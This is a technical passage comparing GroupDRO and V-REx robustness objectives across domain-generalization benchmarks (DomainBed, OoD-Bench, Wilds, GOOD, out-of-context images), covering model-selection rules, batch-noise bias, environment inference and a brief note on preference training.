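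"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" tries 20 random combinations of hyperparameters for every method and every environment hidden during training. It repeats the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. GroupDRO treats each training environment as a group, so it has no guarantee for the hidden one.

V-REx was not in the original study. Krueger and colleagues later ran it on the four cheapest datasets and took the other methods' results from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz. Average accuracy on the hidden environments, in percent, was:

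| Method | Colored MNIST | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 52.0 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 67.5 |
| GroupDRO | 52.0 | 77.2 | 84.1 | 66.9 |
| IRM | 51.8 | 78.1 | 84.4 | 66.6 |
| V-REx | 52.1 | 77.9 | 85.8 | 66.7 |

GroupDRO and V-REx differ most on PACS, by 1.7 points. That is about 2.4 standard errors, but each standard error comes from only three repetitions. Over all seven datasets, GroupDRO averages 65.5% and ERM 67.0%. Most of that gap comes from DomainNet, where GroupDRO scores 33.7% and ERM 41.2%.

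In the version published a year later, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) trained 58,000 networks to compare fourteen methods. No method beat ERM's average by more than one point, and none of the improvements was statistically significant. They point out that most of the methods can match ERM because certain settings, such as a penalty weight of zero, make them behave like it.

### Choosing the settings

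V-REx reached 68.7% accuracy on Colored MNIST in its own paper but 52.1% in DomainBed. Part of this gap reflects a different test rather than a failure to replicate, because DomainBed averages accuracy over three held-out environments, where colour and label agree 90%, 80% and 10% of the time.

When DomainBed holds out the 10% environment, colour predicts better than shape in both training environments, and a network that follows colour scores 10% on the test. When it holds out either of the other two, the training data includes the 10% environment, so colour agrees with the label only about half the time overall. Even ERM then learns shape and can score up to 75%. The average of 10%, 75% and 75% is 53.3%, close to what all four methods achieved. V-REx therefore seems to have learned colour when the 10% environment was held out, the one case where it was supposed to help.

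The rest of the explanation is how each study chose its settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compare three rules:

- *Training-domain validation* selects the model with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training environments. With the usual Colored MNIST training environments, this favours colour, as explained earlier, and therefore a weak penalty.
- *Leave-one-domain-out validation* trains on all but one of the training environments and validates on the one left out. On Colored MNIST this leaves a single environment to train on. The variance of one risk is zero and the largest of one risk is that risk, so V-REx and GroupDRO both reduce to ERM. The search then gives no information about how well a particular β works.
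- *Test-domain validation* uses held-out data from the hidden environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid benchmark, since nobody has such data in the intended application. They limit it to 20 queries and do not allow early stopping.

The first table used training-domain validation. For Colored MNIST, the three rules give:

| Selection rule | ERM | GroupDRO | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
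| Training-domain | 52.0 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 34.2 | 32.2 | 36.3 |
| Test-domain | 58.5 | 61.2 | 70.2 |

IRM beats ERM by 12 points with test-domain validation but has no advantage with training-domain validation. V-REx's 68.7% also came from settings tuned on the test environment, so it does not contradict the 52.1% reported in DomainBed. A model trained with a strong penalty can learn the shape rule, but tuning on validation data from the training environments will not lead to a strong penalty.

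Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. One legitimate option is to tune on a different problem, as Krueger and colleagues did when they used a third robot-control task to choose the settings for the other two.

### Both objectives with test-domain validation

*Fishr* gives DomainBed results for V-REx and GroupDRO on all seven datasets, using test-domain validation:

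| Dataset | ERM | GroupDRO | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 57.8 | 61.1 | 67.0 |
| Rotated MNIST | 97.8 | 97.9 | 97.9 |
| VLCS | 77.6 | 77.4 | 78.1 |
| PACS | 86.7 | 87.1 | 87.2 |
| OfficeHome | 66.4 | 66.2 | 65.7 |
| Terra Incognita | 53.0 | 52.4 | 51.4 |
| DomainNet | 41.3 | 33.4 | 30.1 |
| Average | 68.7 | 67.9 | 68.2 |

On Colored MNIST, the methods rank as the theory predicts. If each method scores about 73% when one of the two easier environments is held out, the averages imply accuracies of about 27% for ERM, 37% for GroupDRO and 55% for V-REx when the colours reverse.

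V-REx's small lead over GroupDRO in the overall average comes entirely from Colored MNIST. Without that dataset, the averages are 70.5% for ERM, 69.1% for GroupDRO and 68.4% for V-REx. If DomainNet is also excluded, the averages are 76.3% for ERM, 76.2% for GroupDRO and 76.1% for V-REx.

DomainNet probably hurts both methods because its environments, which range from photographs to quick doodles, differ greatly in difficulty. Its 345 classes make this worse for V-REx. Random guessing among that many classes has a cross-entropy of 5.8, so the environments' losses can easily differ by 1 or more. An environment whose loss is 1 below the mean gets a negative weight when β exceeds 0.5. V-REx's result also varied a lot between repetitions, with a standard error of 3.7 points.

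Not every invariance penalty does poorly on photographs. Fishr, which penalizes differences between environments in the variance of the gradients across examples, averaged 71.1% accuracy without Colored MNIST, slightly above ERM. That result comes from the paper that proposed Fishr and relies on test-domain validation. On Colored MNIST, Fishr also brought the environments' risks together, although it does not penalize risk differences directly.

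### Small batches and few environments

The original Colored MNIST experiments computed each environment's risk on all its training images at every step. DomainBed uses small batches, and random differences between batches look like differences in risk. Suppose each of $m$ environments contributes $n$ examples to a step, and let $s_e^2$ be the variance of the loss across examples in environment $e$. The expected value of the estimated variance is then

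$$\mathrm{Var}(R)+\frac{m-1}{m^2}\sum_{e=1}^m\frac{s_e^2}{n}$$

The second term penalizes variance across *examples*, which earlier calculations found to be lower for colour than for shape. With error rates as the loss, the colour rule has $s_e^2$ of 0.09 and 0.16 in the two usual training environments, and the shape rule has 0.1875 in both. The batch noise therefore works against shape:

| Examples per environment in a batch | β at which shape beats colour |
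|---|---|
| All | 40 |
| 100 | 46 |
| 32 | 66 |
| 16 | 183 |
| 12 or fewer | none |

With 12 examples or fewer, the colour rule has both the lower mean and the lower expected penalty, so a stronger penalty only increases the preference for colour. The exact thresholds will differ in practice because this calculation compares only the two pure rules and networks train on cross-entropy. Estimating the deviations on two independent batches and multiplying them removes the bias but makes the gradients noisier.

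The largest of several noisy risk estimates is too high on average, since it tends to come from an environment that had an unlucky batch. GroupDRO's online algorithm is less affected because it changes the weights gradually, which averages over many batches.

Larger batches do not make up for having few environments. Suppose the environments are random draws from a population and a fixed predictor has a different risk in each. The predictor's risk in a new environment is then higher than in all $m$ observed ones with probability $1/(m+1)$, whatever the distribution of risks. With the three training environments of PACS, that is 25%. The probability is usually higher for a trained model, because it has been fitted to the observed environments but not the new one.

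The variance of the risks across environments is no easier to estimate. If the risks are normally distributed, the usual estimate from $m$ environments has a relative standard error of $\sqrt{2/(m-1)}$, which is 100% for three environments and still 47% for ten.

### Two kinds of shift

*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) suggests that results differ between datasets because "distribution shift" covers two things. In a *diversity shift*, the test data have features that the training data lack, such as a cartoon style. In a *correlation shift*, the same features appear in both, but their relation to the label changes. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) still uses this distinction.

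Let $p$ and $q$ be the training and test distributions of a feature $z$ that does not determine the label. Let $S$ be the set of values that occur in only one of them and $T$ the set that occur in both. Ye and colleagues define

$$D_{\text{div}}=\frac12\int_S|p(z)-q(z)|\,dz$$

$$D_{\text{cor}}=\frac12\int_T\sqrt{p(z)q(z)}\sum_y|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz$$

Diversity shift and correlation shift both lie between 0 and 1. In Colored MNIST, if red and green are equally common and the share of digits whose color matches the label changes from 10% to 90%, the diversity shift is 0 and the correlation shift is 0.8. If every test digit is blue instead, the diversity shift is 1 and the correlation shift is 0. For real images, Ye and colleagues train a network to tell the two datasets apart and estimate both quantities from its features. On the Colored MNIST examples, this method estimated the correlation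 shift at 0.67 in the first case and the diversity shift at 0.93 in the second.

They then compared sixteen methods, again with 20 random settings and three repetitions. They used a smaller network than DomainBed, and different selection rules for different datasets:

| Dataset | Main shift | Validation data from | ERM | GroupDRO | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | diversity | training environments | 81.5 | 80.4 | 81.8 |
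| OfficeHome | diversity | training environments | 63.3 | 63.2 | 63.5 |
| Terra Incognita | diversity | training environments | 42.6 | 36.8 | 40.7 |
| Camelyon17 | diversity | other shifted data | 94.7 | 95.2 | 94.1 |
| Colored MNIST | correlation | test environment | 29.9 | 32.5 | 56.3 |
| CelebA (modified) | correlation | test environment | 87.2 | 87.5 | 87.3 |
| NICO | correlation | other shifted data | 72.1 | 71.0 | 71.5 |

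Ye and colleagues give a method one point for each dataset where its accuracy is above ERM's by more than ERM's standard error, and subtract one point for each where it is below by more than that. Only GroupDRO and V-REx have positive totals on the three correlation-shift datasets, and both total −1 on the four diversity-shift datasets.

The two methods differ more than their scores suggest. Both positive totals come from Colored MNIST alone, where V-REx gains 26 points of accuracy and GroupDRO gains less than 3. On CelebA and NICO, neither differs from ERM by more than the standard error. The scoring is also sensitive to tiny differences. ERM's standard error on PACS rounds to zero, so V-REx received a point there for a lead of 0.3.

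Test-domain validation may also have helped V-REx on Colored MNIST. Ye and colleagues defend its use, arguing that high training accuracy often goes with low test accuracy when correlations change. The choice is reasonable, but it means that the selection rule in their study changes with the type of shift.

Unsurprisingly, neither objective helps with diversity shifts. If cartoons are harder to classify than photographs, the difference in risk reflects that difficulty and gives little information about which features will still work on sketches. GroupDRO devotes more of the model's capacity to cartoons, and V-REx may make the model worse on photographs.

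### Natural shifts and molecules

*Wilds* (2020) is a benchmark of distribution shifts that occur in practice, such as those between hospitals, cameras, countries, time periods and users. It includes only datasets on which the shift substantially lowers performance. The original experiments included GroupDRO and IRM but not V-REx, so they do not compare the two objectives directly.

One of its datasets, Camelyon17, is in the table above and involves detecting tumours in tissue images from a hospital that contributed no training data. GroupDRO scored 1.1 points higher than V-REx, one of its few leads, and ERM scored between them.

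For molecules, GOOD's *Leaderboard* reports both methods. GOOD is a benchmark for models that take graphs as input, and in its HIV dataset the task is to predict whether a molecule inhibits the virus. The environments differ either in the molecules' core structure (the scaffold) or in their size. In the "covariate" versions only the inputs change, while in the "concept" versions their relation to the label changes. The scores are averages over ten runs:

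| Split | ERM | GroupDRO | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold, covariate | 69.6 | 68.2 | 69.3 |
| Scaffold, concept | 72.5 | 71.5 | 72.2 |
| Size, covariate | 59.2 | 57.8 | 58.5 |
| Size, concept | 61.9 | 59.8 | 61.2 |

ERM ranks first, V-REx second and GroupDRO third in all four splits. None of V-REx's leads over GroupDRO exceeds two standard errors, and the splits use the same molecules, so this is only weak evidence that V-REx is better than GroupDRO. It is slightly stronger evidence that neither method improves on ERM here, even when the relation to the label changes.

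### Objects out of context

The comparisons look better for GroupDRO when the test data contain the same groups as the training data in different proportions. Madras and Zemel (2021), in *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems*, built such tests from ordinary photographs with detailed labels. They defined the difficult images in two ways:

- The first definition uses a context object that usually appears with the target and takes up more of the picture, such as a road for cars. The difficult images show a car with little or no road, or a road without a car.
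- The second compares the captions of an image with those of typical images of the target. A distant cow in a picture of a giraffe is difficult by this definition.

They kept twelve recognition tasks on which ERM did particularly badly on the difficult images. GroupDRO and IRM received four environments, one for each combination of target and context object. CVaR worked on single examples without environment labels. The measure is the probability that the model ranks a random image with the target above a random one without it:

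| Difficult images | ERM | CVaR | Reweighted environments | GroupDRO | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or misleading object | 0.865 | 0.873 | 0.905 | 0.911 | 0.899 |
| Unusual scene | 0.826 | 0.837 | 0.849 | 0.849 | 0.844 |
| Waterbirds | 0.691 | 0.703 | 0.744 | 0.929 | 0.788 |

GroupDRO is far ahead on Waterbirds, but on natural photographs simple reweighting does about as well. Madras and Zemel conclude that partly artificial datasets may overstate what GroupDRO can do, and that having relevant environment labels matters more than the choice of method. All the environment-based methods also lose some of their advantage when the test concerns the whole scene, which the four environments describe less well.

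GroupDRO's lead over IRM depends partly on the measure. On Waterbirds, GroupDRO's worst-group error rate is 10.8% and IRM's is 12.7%, a much smaller difference than the table suggests. The tuning may also favour GroupDRO, because Madras and Zemel chose each method's settings to minimize the larger of two validation losses, which is close to GroupDRO's objective. One loss was on difficult images with the target and the other on difficult images without it. CVaR therefore used environment labels for tuning, though not in training.

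Madras and Zemel compared a worst-case objective with an invariance penalty, IRM. Their results don't show how a variance penalty would perform, because they did not test V-REx and IRM penalizes something different.

### When the environments are unknown

Environment inference, proposed by Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, tries to supply missing environment or group labels. It first trains an ordinary reference model, then divides the data so that this model violates IRM's invariance condition as much as possible. The resulting partitions can serve as environments for an invariance method or as groups for GroupDRO.

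Colored MNIST shows why this can work. If the reference model predicts from colour, a natural division puts the images whose colour and label agree in one group and the rest in another. This has the same effect as the earlier division by label and colour. GroupDRO then selects a model that uses shape, and V-REx does too, even without a penalty, if the two groups are weighted equally.

But environment inference can fail if the reference model follows *shape*, because the same kind of division then separates the correct labels from the flipped ones. The shape rule has error rates of 0% and 100% on the two sides, while the colour rule has 15% on both, so both objectives select colour. Environment inference therefore depends on the reference model having learned the spurious feature, which someone without environment labels may be unable to check.

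In *Systematic generalisation with group invariant predictions* (2021), Ahmed, Bengio and colleagues studied inferred partitions on three synthetic datasets. They found that invariance methods could improve on the ERM reference model even without shifted validation data, which is encouraging given how much the DomainBed results depend on validation. However, they designed the datasets to have a dominant spurious correlation, which favours this approach.

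### Can these benchmarks reveal spurious features?

ERM's success in DomainBed could mean either that the other methods fail to remove spurious features or that removing them would not have raised test accuracy. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz already asked whether some of their datasets were suitable, noting that someone who wanted to classify cartoons could simply label a few.

In 2025, Salaudeen and colleagues developed the second explanation in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* On many benchmarks, models with higher accuracy on the training distribution also have higher accuracy on the shifted test data. They argue that a benchmark able to detect reliance on spurious features should not show this strong positive relation. Colored MNIST meets their criterion, because a classifier that uses colour is 10 points more accurate than one that uses shape in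 training, but 65 points less accurate at test. On datasets that don't meet the criterion, a tie between ERM and V-REx is not evidence that V-REx failed to find an invariant predictor.

The size of the shift can also determine which objective looks better on a single test environment. On Colored MNIST, a classifier using colour would be 5 points more accurate than one using shape if colour matched the label 80% of the time, but 5 points less accurate if it matched 70% of the time. *Beyond Static Evaluations* (2023) recommends testing across a range of shift sizes where possible.

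Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) add synthetic distribution shifts to IRM's penalty to make up for training environments that are too similar. They report better results than other variants of IRM, but that comparison does not show how worst-case and variance objectives rank.

### Language models

All the comparisons above concern classifiers. Few direct comparisons exist for language models, although both families of objective have influenced *preference training*, in which a model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers.

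Ramesh, Hu and colleagues proposed a worst-case method in 2024, group robust preference optimization, which gives more weight to groups of people whose preferences the model fits badly. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues proposed an invariance method that automatically divides the data into groups on which the model's performance differs as much as possible, then trains the model to do well on the harder ones. The two papers mainly compare their methods with ordinary preference training, so they do not show which objective is better for training on preferences.

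Neither objective can resolve a real disagreement between groups. Suppose one group chooses the shorter of two answers 90% of the time and another group does so 40% of the time. The model must predict a single probability $p$ that the shorter answer is chosen, and its loss is cross-entropy. The two groups' losses are equal only at $p=0.5$, where both are 0.69. This is also the lowest possible worst-group loss, so GroupDRO and V-REx with a large enough β both train the model to have almost no preference. A model given the group as an input could achieve a lower loss on both.

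None of these studies compares the two objectives for training on reasoning tasks, such as mathematics problems. The "groups" in group relative policy optimization, a widely used method, are sets of answers to the same question, and the method scores each answer relative to the others in its set. Despite its name, it neither minimizes the largest risk across data sources nor penalizes differences in risk between them.
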